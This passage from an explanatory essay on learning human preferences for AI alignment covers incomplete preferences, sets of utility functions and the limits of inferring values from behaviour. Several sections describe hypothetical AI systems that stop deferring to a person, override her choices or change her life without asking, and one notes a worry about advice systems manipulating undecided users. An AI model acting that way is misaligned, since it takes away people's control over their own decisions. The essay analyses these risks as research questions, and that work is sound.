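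In the three-stage model, a student might evaluate each bet by its chance of winning and the amount at stake, then give the amount more weight when setting a price. The ranking can then reverse even though the evaluations stay the same. Dietrich and List's theory also lets the situation affect which properties motivate a person, but it keeps a fixed ranking of every combination of properties. The three-stage model may have no such ranking.

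Like Dietrich and List's theory, the model can be tested only with a further hypothesis, here about how the context sets the weights. For bets, the hypothesis is that payoffs count for more when people answer with an amount of money. Tversky and colleagues used the same idea to explain another kind of reversal in choices about time. Nobody has a comparable rule for how people weigh freedom against security, so the model makes few predictions about the emigrant.

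A learner could try to infer a person's evaluations and weights from their decisions, much as Bayesian theory of mind infers beliefs and desires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about what a person means by "helpful" or "novel". They suggest taking these meanings from language models, which have learned from human writing how people use these words, and building them into a more structured model of how people decide.

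### Sets of utility functions

Some people can't say how much security they would give up for more freedom, even on a single occasion with plenty of time to think. Their preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them.

The economist Robert Aumann studied such preferences in 1962 by removing Completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He showed that some utility function still gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the person prefers. But this function also ranks pairs that the person doesn't rank, so nobody could recover the person's preferences from it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of utility functions. They showed that if preferences over lotteries satisfy Transitivity, Independence and a suitable form of Continuity, there is a set for which one lottery is at least as good as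 another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If one function gives the first lottery a higher expected utility and another function gives the second a higher one, the person neither prefers one lottery to the other nor is indifferent between them.

Suppose the emigrant scores lives from 0 to 10 for freedom and for security. Life A, in the democracy, scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security. Life B, abroad, scores 3 and 8. Each function in the set is a weighted average of the two scores, and the weight on freedom can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The table also includes A+, which is the same as A but slightly more secure.

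| Life | Freedom | Security | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| A+ | 9 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.75 | 6.4 |

B is better than A if freedom has a weight of 0.4, but worse if the weight is 0.6. The functions rank the two lives differently, so the emigrant prefers neither. She doesn't like them equally either, because then any improvement to A would make her prefer A to B. A+ is better than A at every weight, but B still scores higher than A+ at 0.4, by 6.0 to 5.1. The emigrant therefore prefers A+ to A but still can't rank A+ against B.

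A single function with a weight of 0.5 loses this information. It puts A+ ahead of both A and B by 0.25, although the emigrant is sure that A+ is better than A and can't compare A+ with B.

The set still settles many questions. If the security of life A rose above 4, A would beat B at every weight in the range. But it is hard to believe that anyone's hesitation ends at exactly 4, which is a weakness of the approach. The limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are also no easier to measure than a single weight, and a learner that got them wrong would either ask too many questions or settle matters the person hadn't settled.

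A system that uses a set of functions also needs a rule for choosing. It could reject only the options that another option beats on every function, or it could keep only the options that come first on at least one function. These rules can give different results. A compromise life that scored 5.2 for both freedom and security would score 5.2 at every weight. Neither A nor B beats it throughout the range, so the first rule keeps it. But at every weight at least one of A and B scores 5.5 or more, so the compromise never comes first and the second rule excludes it.

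### What a learner infers from a forced choice

Labellers normally have to pick one of the two responses they see, and few training methods let them answer "I can't compare them". Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how forcing a choice can mislead a learner.

Researchers have studied a game in which a robot tries to do what is best for a human by her own standards, which it learns from her choices. The robot can carry out a new plan immediately, leave things as they are, or defer to her by proposing the plan and letting her switch it off. If she never makes mistakes, deferring is always at least as good as the other two options. If she makes mistakes and the robot has no doubt about what she wants, it never defers, since she might reject a plan that the robot considers better.

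Benavoli and colleagues then consider a human who is fully rational but has two utility functions. If someone forces her to choose between options on which the functions disagree, she combines them using a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. They prove that to the robot she looks like someone who makes random errors. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on her two functions. Let t be her average weight on the first function and τ a measure of how much that weight varies. The probability that she chooses x is then roughly

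P(x) = Φ( [t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] / [τ × |d₁ − d₂|] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The top of the fraction is the difference between the options at her average weight. The bottom is the apparent noise, which tends to be large when the two functions pull in opposite directions.

If the emigrant's two functions are her freedom and security scores, with an average weight of 0.5 and τ equal to 0.05, her weight nearly always falls between 0.4 and 0.6. She will choose A over B half the time and A+ over B about 67% of the time. But she will choose A+ over A practically every time, because A+ is no worse on either function.

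The Boltzmann model can't reproduce this pattern. If she chooses A and B equally often, the model gives them the same utility, so it predicts that she will choose A+ over A only as often as she chooses A+ over B. A learner that assumes the same error rate everywhere will conclude that she is unreliable, but one that looked for such patterns could find that her apparent errors are concentrated in the hard trade-offs.

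That conclusion could lead the robot to change her life without asking her. Suppose that B is her present life and the robot can move her to A+. If the robot is certain that freedom has a weight of 0.5, it values A+ at 5.75 and B at 5.5. Asking her would lead to A+ 67% of the time and to B otherwise, for an average value of about 5.67. The robot therefore expects a better result from moving her without asking.

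Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a rational human can report that options are incomparable, deferring to her is again never worse than the alternatives. The learner has to estimate several utility functions instead of one. In a simulation with two hidden functions, their program recovered the shape of both from 100 choices among 60 options. The simulated person could select more than one option in each choice.

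They also distinguish incomparability from a limited ability to notice small differences. A person with one utility function might not be able to tell two nearly equal wines apart, and might answer "I can't say" to both kinds of question. The small improvement helps to distinguish incomparability from limited discernment. In their model of limited discernment, someone who can't detect a difference of 0.25 between A+ and B also can't detect the same difference between A+ and A, but the emigrant easily detects that A+ is better than A.

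These are mathematical results about an idealised person, and they don't establish how often real labellers face incomparable options. A forced choice also doesn't always lead the robot to stop deferring, since a robot that remains unsure of her utilities may still ask. The risk that it stops is greatest for a learner that keeps only its best estimate. In 1,000 simulated games with an error-prone human, such a learner never deferred, while three that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

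### Building one function from partial preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts that people's preferences are incomplete, contradictory and easy to influence, but in his 2019 research agenda he still aims to synthesise a person's preferences into a single utility function.

Armstrong's procedure begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within a simple mental picture that leaves out nearly everything else about the world. Someone might picture a country with elections and the same country without them, and prefer the first. Brief hypothetical questions can prompt comparisons that the person wouldn't otherwise have made.

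Next, the procedure collects meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be less swayed by fear. It then extends each partial preference from the simple picture to complete outcomes and weights it by how strongly the person holds it. Finally, it puts the results on a common scale and adds them up. Meta-preferences adjust the weights and help resolve contradictions, and default rules apply where the person has no view.

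Suppose, with invented numbers, that the emigrant's judgements give freedom a weight of 3. Her calm judgements give security a weight of 2, and a judgement she makes just after reading about a bank collapse adds another 4. She also wishes she were less swayed by fear. If the procedure halves the weight of the frightened judgement, security gets 4 in total, and B beats A by 41 to 35. If it ignores that judgement, security gets 2, and A beats B by 31 to 25.

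Both rules are consistent with her wish, but they lead to opposite verdicts. Armstrong aims for an adequate function, meaning that a world optimised for it would not be a disaster by the person's own standards, and he doesn't claim that there is one correct synthesis. That is a reasonable aim if most acceptable rules lead to similar worlds. In the emigrant's case, however, the choice of rule settles the question she couldn't settle herself. The hypothetical questions also share the problem with the bets, since different ways of asking could produce different partial preferences before the synthesis begins.

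### Norms in place of preferences

A more radical response is to stop treating preferences as the target of AI alignment. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far researchers currently rely on preferences by recording what 94 papers on value alignment assumed about values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles.

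Some of these figures partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. All 94 cite at least one of four influential works, most of which are about reinforcement learning from human feedback. They note that this method has utility maximisation built into it. The judgements also varied in reliability, with pairs of readers agreeing about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 54% of the time on whether it treated value as one thing or many.

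Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to a view of values as individual, static and reducible to a single kind of good. This claim is too strong, because a utility function only reproduces a ranking, and someone who cares about freedom and security for separate reasons may still be able to rank every combination of the two. The criticism is stronger against papers that never ask whether people can rank outcomes this way. Smart and colleagues would like researchers to learn from anthropologists, who study how values take on meaning in particular societies, but they don't offer a formal record that a machine could use in place of a utility function.

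Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more specific alternative, aligning each system with the norms of its role. They think developers already do this to some extent. A labeller who marks which of two answers follows the instructions better is applying a standard for assistants. The labels are evidence about that standard, though developers usually describe them as preferences.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should work out collectively. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants and puts the person's values ahead of passing requests. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help someone take revenge. It would help a person facing a hard choice like the emigrant's to understand both lives, and would remain neutral about which is better.

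Neutrality of this kind may require the system itself to have incomplete preferences. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for each mathematics problem it solves and 2 for each conversation with someone in distress. If it adds up its scores over a day, it has a reason to steer its users towards mathematics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should rank two courses of events against each other only if the same requests arrive at the same times in both. It would then try to do well at each task and have no preference about which tasks it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

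An assistant that follows role norms still needs a record of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it has to learn what each user prefers, and a system that books holidays can't learn that from the ideal of a good assistant. The norms can also conflict, as when the most helpful answer to a question might harm someone else. The assistant then has to weigh one norm against another, which is the same difficulty as weighing freedom against security.

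### The case for a single function

Defenders of utility functions can reply that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the emigrant will live one life or the other. If an assistant refuses to compare them, she keeps the life she has. Either result is consistent with some weight on freedom. If she stays with B when she could have had A+, for instance, she has acted as though that weight were at most 0.48.

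A fixed weight also keeps separate decisions from undermining each other. Suppose that on Monday she gives freedom a weight of 0.4 and trades 5 points of freedom for 4 points of security. On Tuesday she gives freedom a weight of 0.6 and trades 5 points of security for 4 points of freedom. Each trade is an improvement by that day's weight, but together they leave her with one point less of each. This loss is avoidable even with incomplete preferences, because she could remember Monday's trade and refuse Tuesday's, but with a fixed weight she wouldn't need to keep track.

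The other main reply is that a utility function is only an approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and would give little guidance about any future not on it. Utility functions are useful because they are compact, and any replacement should be compact too. They also accept a single utility function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

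A defender might also treat the range of weights as uncertainty about one true weight, as the robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* would. Such a robot has a reason to ask before it acts. But it expects the answers to narrow the range, and if the emigrant has no settled weight, the answers have nothing to converge on. If asking is impossible or impractical, the robot will maximise expected utility over the range. When every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, that is the same as using 0.5, so the robot will choose A+ over B.

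An error like this about groceries leaves someone with a slightly worse dinner. It matters more for a system that advises millions of people on careers or where to live, because it would push everyone who was undecided in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a system might even manipulate people who had not yet formed a preference into the careers it rates highest.

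## Can behaviour separate what people value from the mistakes they make?

Whether a system stores people's values as one utility function, a set of utility functions or the norms of a role, it has to learn much of the content from what people do. But people do some things because they value the results and others by mistake. A system that confuses the two will either help someone repeat a mistake or try to stop them from getting what they want.

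### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

If every outcome has a reward of 0, any behaviour is optimal, including a commuter's walk through the park. A learner that assumes only that people act optimally can therefore never rule out this reward function, however much behaviour it observes. A household robot that used it would have no reason to choose one action over another, even to keep scorpions out of the bedroom.

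The assumption of Boltzmann choice removes this particular problem. If every option has a utility of 0, someone who chooses between cake and fruit each day should take each about half the time. The chance that they take cake 30 days in a row is about one in a billion, so a learner that saw this could conclude that they value the two differently. But this evidence counts against the zero function only because the learner has already assumed something about how people make mistakes.

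Some ambiguity does no harm. If a learner can't tell whether someone's rewards for tea and coffee are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, it will still bring them coffee. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two reward functions are interchangeable in this way. In a given environment, they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

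- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward
- potential shaping, which gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves

For the same commuter, each step of delay again multiplies a reward by 0.9. Suppose that entering the park earns 9 extra points and leaving it one step later loses 10. When the commuter enters, that future loss counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, which cancels the bonus and leaves the best route unchanged.

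Ambiguity between candidate utility functions is harmful if the best act depends on which one is correct. A learner can sometimes remove the ambiguity by watching people in new circumstances, as when Miriam declines the flu jab once she is immune. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that may remain even then, because the learner doesn't know how rational the person is.

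### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. The person's behaviour, π, is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

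Suppose that a woman eats cake every day. The table gives three compatible explanations, with a reward of 0 for going without cake.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | How a system should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Does whatever has the highest reward | 1 | Bring her cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | Does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | Keep cake away from her |
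| Creature of habit with no preference | Eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | Neither matters to her |

All three predict that she will eat cake tomorrow, so watching her do it can't favour one over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every behaviour π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The creature of habit has a planner like this. She would eat cake every day whether its reward were −1 or 1, so her behaviour contains no information about the reward. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

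The other two explanations can also account for everything a person does. A learner can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and assume that they always take the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this assumption, someone who trips on the stairs wanted to trip. The learner can also change the reward of 1 to −1 and assume that the person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which explains the same behaviour as that of someone who hates everything they do and always chooses the worst option.

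Ambiguity on this scale can lead to very bad choices. Suppose a system must either bring the woman cake or keep it from her, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. The wrong choice then has a regret of 2, which is how far it falls short of the best she could have had. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0, so its regret is 1 whichever choice is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no strategy can guarantee less regret than this, because whatever the system does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

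Even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not be enough to separate its values from its mistakes. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine that keeps pressing one button. If an outsider flips a switch, the machine presses a second button instead, and flipping the switch again sends it back to the first. The machine's complete program is compatible with three readings. The machine may value only the first button, in which case the switch forces it to act against its values, as brain surgery might do to a person. It may value only the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it values.

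### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not exclude the cake-hater, although that explanation seems needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Suppose the simplest planner and reward function that together produce the person's behaviour take a million lines of code to write down. A few more lines can convert that behaviour into any of the three degenerate explanations, for example by assigning 1 to whatever the program outputs and 0 to everything else. The degenerate explanations therefore need only a few lines more than a million, so they are always among the simplest.

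Other measures of simplicity do little better. If a program must also run quickly, the creature of habit still passes because her planner ignores the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three pure cases, but a mixture can still pass, such as someone who is a creature of habit on weekdays and fully rational at weekends.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, which reverses the signs in both the planner and the reward function. A comment in *It is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions* describes a chess program that searches for the move with the highest score, where a high score means a win. If a programmer reverses the scores and makes the program search for the lowest one, it plays the same moves. The two versions are almost equally long, and which is shorter may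 depend only on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the highest number or the lowest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would count against it. A sensible explanation has to describe each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The degenerate explanations don't need this detail, because each treats either nothing or everything as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a simple rule for extracting values from behaviour, although people have studied rationality for thousands of years.

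These arguments show that a sensible explanation would be long, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If people pursue values in biased ways, even the shortest program for their behaviour may have to represent those values and biases. In that case, the sensible explanation would be as simple as any other, but it would be only a few lines shorter than the degenerate explanations and barely shorter than its mirror image.

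The three explanations of the cake-eater agree on every observation of her, but they differ on whether a system should bring her cake or take it away. Physicists can accept rival theories that fit the same observations, because engineers would build the same bridge with any of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it can't deduce from observation. One example would be that people usually move towards what they value.

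A reader of Armstrong's essay thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to separate values from mistakes. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves instead. The perfectly irrational explanation implies that they wanted to be stabbed, and the empty one implies that they didn't care, so this single example seemed to rule out both. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but replied that a great many others would remain, and that excluding enough of them would amount to writing the right function by hand. The example also relies on the normative assumption that the reader didn't want to be stabbed.

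### Why unlimited data doesn't remove the problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without using the theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. His "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls it easy because it removes the practical obstacles, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

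Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this table already predicts the person perfectly. A system that acted on it would only imitate the person, including their mistakes. To do better, the system needs an error model that identifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also doesn't expect a principled answer from biology, since the most likely account of what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an AI system to pursue for them. Simple error models can be good enough for narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one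 place to another, but he thinks they probably won't work for designing a city or running a company.

A system that models someone as bad at pursuing their own goals has a reason to stop deferring to them, as does the robot with no uncertainty about what a human wants. If the system's model of the person's errors is wrong, it may override choices the person got right.

### How wrong a choice model can be

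No simple model of human behaviour is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate asked how wrong a choice model can be before a learner using it infers misleading rewards, even with unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if a learner using it still infers a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one.

By this standard, the assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates any error that leaves the best action the most likely one in every situation, provided the person sometimes takes each of the other actions.

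Suppose someone likes walking to work best, taking the bus second and driving least, but drives more than they'd like because the car keys hang by the door. They walk on 50% of days, drive on 30% and take the bus on 20%. A Boltzmann learner will infer correctly that walking is best, although the person isn't a Boltzmann chooser, but it will wrongly rank driving above taking the bus. Skalse and Abate prove that if a Boltzmann learner is to get the whole ranking of possible behaviour right, it can be wrong only about β, the parameter for how reliably the person chooses.

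This robustness doesn't extend to a mistake that someone makes more often than not. Three-year-olds who usually point at the larger tray don't meet the condition, and neither does the woman who eats cake every day if she would be better off without it.

The discount rate is a fragile part of the model. Suppose someone values a small prize at 10 and a large one at 12, and each year of waiting multiplies a prize's value by 0.9. They would rather wait two years for the large prize than one year for the small one, because 9.7 is more than 9. But if the large prize took five years, it would be worth about 7.1, and they would choose the small one.

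Now suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.5. It can explain the two-year wait only by inferring that the large prize is worth at least twice as much as the small one. The inferred values reproduce the person's choices as long as the learner keeps the wrong factor. But if engineers later correct the factor and keep the values, waiting five years for the large prize will seem worth at least 11.8, against 9 for waiting a year for the small one. The system will then choose the five-year wait, which the person would have refused.

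Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, unless the person's actions make no difference to what happens next. The same is true if the learner is wrong about what actions lead to. Robustness here requires the inferred rewards to have exactly the right optimal behaviour, but a small error may do little harm. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 would infer that the large prize is between 1.12 and 1.59 times as good as the small one, and any ratio below 1.52 leads to the right choices.

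Some experimental evidence supports this more hopeful reading. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and improving the models reduced those errors.

### People who are still learning what they like

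Most methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while they are being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose choices improve with experience. Its example is someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. An observer, such as a recommendation system, sees only which films the person picks, not how much they enjoy them.

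Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. Regret is the total reward they would have received from always choosing the best option, minus the total reward they did receive.

Under this assumption, the observer can recover only the best action. Suppose the person always picks thrillers over comedies. Rewards of 1 for thrillers and 0 for comedies would explain this, but so would rewards of 0.5 for each. If the observer guesses 0.75 and 0.25, each number is wrong by 0.25 on either explanation, and no guess has a smaller worst-case error. Seeing more films chosen doesn't reduce this error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of films. Recommending a good film is much easier, because the observer can recommend whatever the person chose last time.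 If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these recommendations is at most 1 point more than the limit on the person's regret.

The alternative is to assume that the person is a Boltzmann learner, whose estimates of the rewards get closer to the truth but who still sometimes chooses worse options. The observer can then infer the differences in reward from how often the person chooses each option. If the person watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%, and β is 1, the observer infers that the reward for thrillers is ln 2 (about 0.7) higher than for comedies, and that the reward for comedies is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than for horror films.

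Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on this method's error across the whole reward function. If the person learns quickly enough, the observer's total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of films, so the average error shrinks. The limit applies only after the person has tried every option, and it is loose if they choose some options very rarely. The observer must also know β. A similar limit for the quality of the observer's recommendations is still a conjecture.

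Someone who sometimes chooses against their preferences can reveal more about how strong those preferences are. If a person never picks a horror film, an observer can't tell whether they mildly dislike the genre or can't bear it, but an occasional pick helps show which. This inference works only if the person's lapses follow the Boltzmann pattern, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't capture people's limited ability to work out what is best.

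These guarantees don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because each depends on an assumption about the planner. For the woman who eats cake every day, the no-regret assumption implies that nothing else would be much better for her, since otherwise she would eventually have stopped. This rules out the possibility that her habit is a lifelong lapse. Under the same assumption, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit would count as content to smoke.

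### Which replies answer the theorem

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes using resource rationality to limit the mistakes a learner should consider. On this theory, many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for instance, saves someone from planning the same action every day. The perfectly irrational cake-hater becomes implausible, because finding the worst action takes as much thought as finding the best one and brings her no benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this approach may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

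This approach has produced working systems. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who think ahead a little, act and then plan again. Their system can infer what someone was trying to do even when the plan fails.

Resource rationality narrows the possibilities but can leave several open. Suppose the effort of resisting cake lowers the woman's utility by 3 points a day. She will eat cake if she loves it, but also if eating it makes her up to 3 points worse off. If she eats it, the learner can conclude that its value to her is at least −3, but can't tell whether it is positive. This limit depends on the figure for effort, which the learner can't work out from her cake-eating alone.

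A comment in *Reward learning summary* suggests favouring planners that would earn a high reward on average across many randomly chosen reward functions, since evolution presumably favoured competent minds. This rule counts against both the cake-hater and the creature of habit. But a fully rational planner would score highest, so a learner that relied heavily on the rule would tend to treat every mistake as something the person wanted.

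Another reply is that learners can use what people say. Suppose a learner assigns a 50% probability to the woman loving cake and 50% to her regretting eating it. It assumes that 70% of people who regret eating cake would say so, and that 10% of people who love cake would say the same. If she tells a friend that she wishes she ate less cake, the probability of regret rises to 87.5%. A learner that assumed people say the opposite of what they feel would swap the two percentages, and the same remark would lower the probability to 12.5%.

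Speech alone doesn't get around the theorem, because it is a kind of behaviour and Christiano's complete table already includes it. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is easier to defend than most assumptions about why they eat cake. People also make different mistakes in speech than in action. For example, someone who can't resist cake can still complain about eating it.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could help for similar reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice staying in a poker game against Bob with a strong hand. She may want his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his confident play that his hand is even better. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the odds and not on Bob's manner, wanting his money would be the better explanation. To get this evidence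 from her brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

The last reply starts from the fact that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they haven't learned from observation alone. A learner could use the same assumptions. De Font-Reaulx relies on something like this when he suggests using prior knowledge of a shopper's tastes to judge whether the shopper picked up anchovies by mistake.

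People don't always share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Nearly everyone would agree that a child who points at five treats and gets two has made a mistake, but people would agree much less about whether someone who works every weekend loves the job or can't stop.

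Shared assumptions are still the best answer to the theorem, and resource rationality is useful mainly for making some of them precise, but neither refutes it. The theorem concerns a learner whose only evidence is behaviour, and the further argument about Occam's razor adds only a preference for simple explanations. Designers don't have to limit a system in this way, since it can learn from people's conversations and writing which explanations they consider reasonable. It can't learn from the same evidence that their opinions deserve to be trusted, so its designers have to assume it.

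### What evidence would settle the matter

However much behaviour researchers observe, they cannot use it to choose between explanations that predict it equally well. They could answer a narrower question by building artificial agents with known values and many different biases, then testing whether one set of assumptions recovers every agent's values. The most informative agents would have biases that nobody considered when choosing the assumptions.

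Researchers could fit several plausible choice models to one person's behaviour and compare the recommendations that follow from each. If the recommendations are all the same, the ambiguity is harmless for that person and that kind of decision. If they differ, researchers could remove the supposed cause of the mistake. They could, for example, ask the woman to order her food a week in advance, when no cake is in front of her. If she stops ordering cake and is still glad about it months later, temptation explains her old behaviour better than a love of cake does. If she keeps ordering it and doesn't regret it after time to reflect, she probably likes it.

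A sceptic could reply that she is most irrational when she plans ahead and shows her real values only when the cake is in front of her. Observing more of her behaviour would not refute this. Anyone who rejects it is assuming that her calm judgements should count for more than her choices under temptation.

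## Do people meet the assumptions of the representation?

Suppose a learner had the right account of a person's mistakes and could set all of them aside. The preferences that remained would fit a single utility function only if they had a particular structure. They would have to be:

- complete: the person can rank any two options or call them equal
- transitive: the ranking contains no cycles
- independent: whatever two gambles have in common doesn't affect which one the person prefers
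- stable: the ranking stays the same over time and under different descriptions of the options
- about outcomes only: the route to an outcome matters only if the description of the outcome includes it

Completeness, Transitivity and Independence are among the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Stability is implicit in the theorem, which describes one person's preferences at one moment. Learning from evidence gathered over months and from several kinds of question requires stability as an additional assumption.

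### Can people rank any two options?

Most experiments can't detect incomplete preferences, because participants have to choose something. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) avoided this problem in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* by letting participants leave the choice to a random device. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other had known proportions, and the chance of winning from it fell from 100% to 0% over 21 decisions, in steps of five percentage points. In each decision, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case the device picked for them.

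Someone with complete preferences should consider the urns equally good, and so use the random device, at most once. If the unknown urn seems exactly as good as a 45% chance of winning, it is better than a 40% chance and worse than a 50% chance. But 48% of participants used the device at least twice. The sample was small because the main analysis excluded 20 of the 55 participants, who had made plainly bad choices at the ends of the scale, but including them gave similar results. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because in another group, which was offered a sure €7.50 instead of the unknown urn, 90% used the device at most once.

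Some people may simply like leaving things to chance. A later experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, separated this explanation from incomplete preferences. Of the people who behaved this way, about half fitted incomplete preferences, a third fitted a taste for randomising, and the rest fitted both. A taste for randomising is no easier for a utility function to represent, because the expected utility of a coin toss between two options is halfway between theirs, so the toss can never be better than both.

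In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say directly when they couldn't rank two options. They recruited 639 Americans online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could prefer either gamble, rank them the same or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm estimated each participant's preferences from their other answers, and could then choose a gamble to determine their payment. Participants therefore had a reason to report their rankings honestly and no reason to guess when they didn't have one.

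Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all comparisons got that answer. Uncertainty about the word of the day wasn't the main cause, since 37% of people did so in a version with stated odds. The figure rose to 76% among 200 people who faced some deliberately complicated gambles with missing information.

The same 639 people also made every comparison without the option to say "don't know" or "the same". They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when free not to choose, and their choices violated Transitivity far more often. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal incompleteness people aren't aware of, which would apply to 95% of participants. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because if people made random slips 14% of the time, more than 99% of them would reverse at least once in 46 comparisons. The stronger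 evidence is that reversals were most common on the questions that other participants said they couldn't answer.

For simple gambles, then, a learner that assumes Completeness will rarely be wrong. But cash prizes are among the easiest options to compare. When Completeness fails, as it does for the emigrant choosing between freedom and security, a learner that forces a choice will mistake hesitation for error. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues find that letting people decline to choose can help separate hesitation from irrationality.

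### Do preferences run in circles?

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on Transitivity in 1969. He used five gambles:

| Prize | Chance of winning | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

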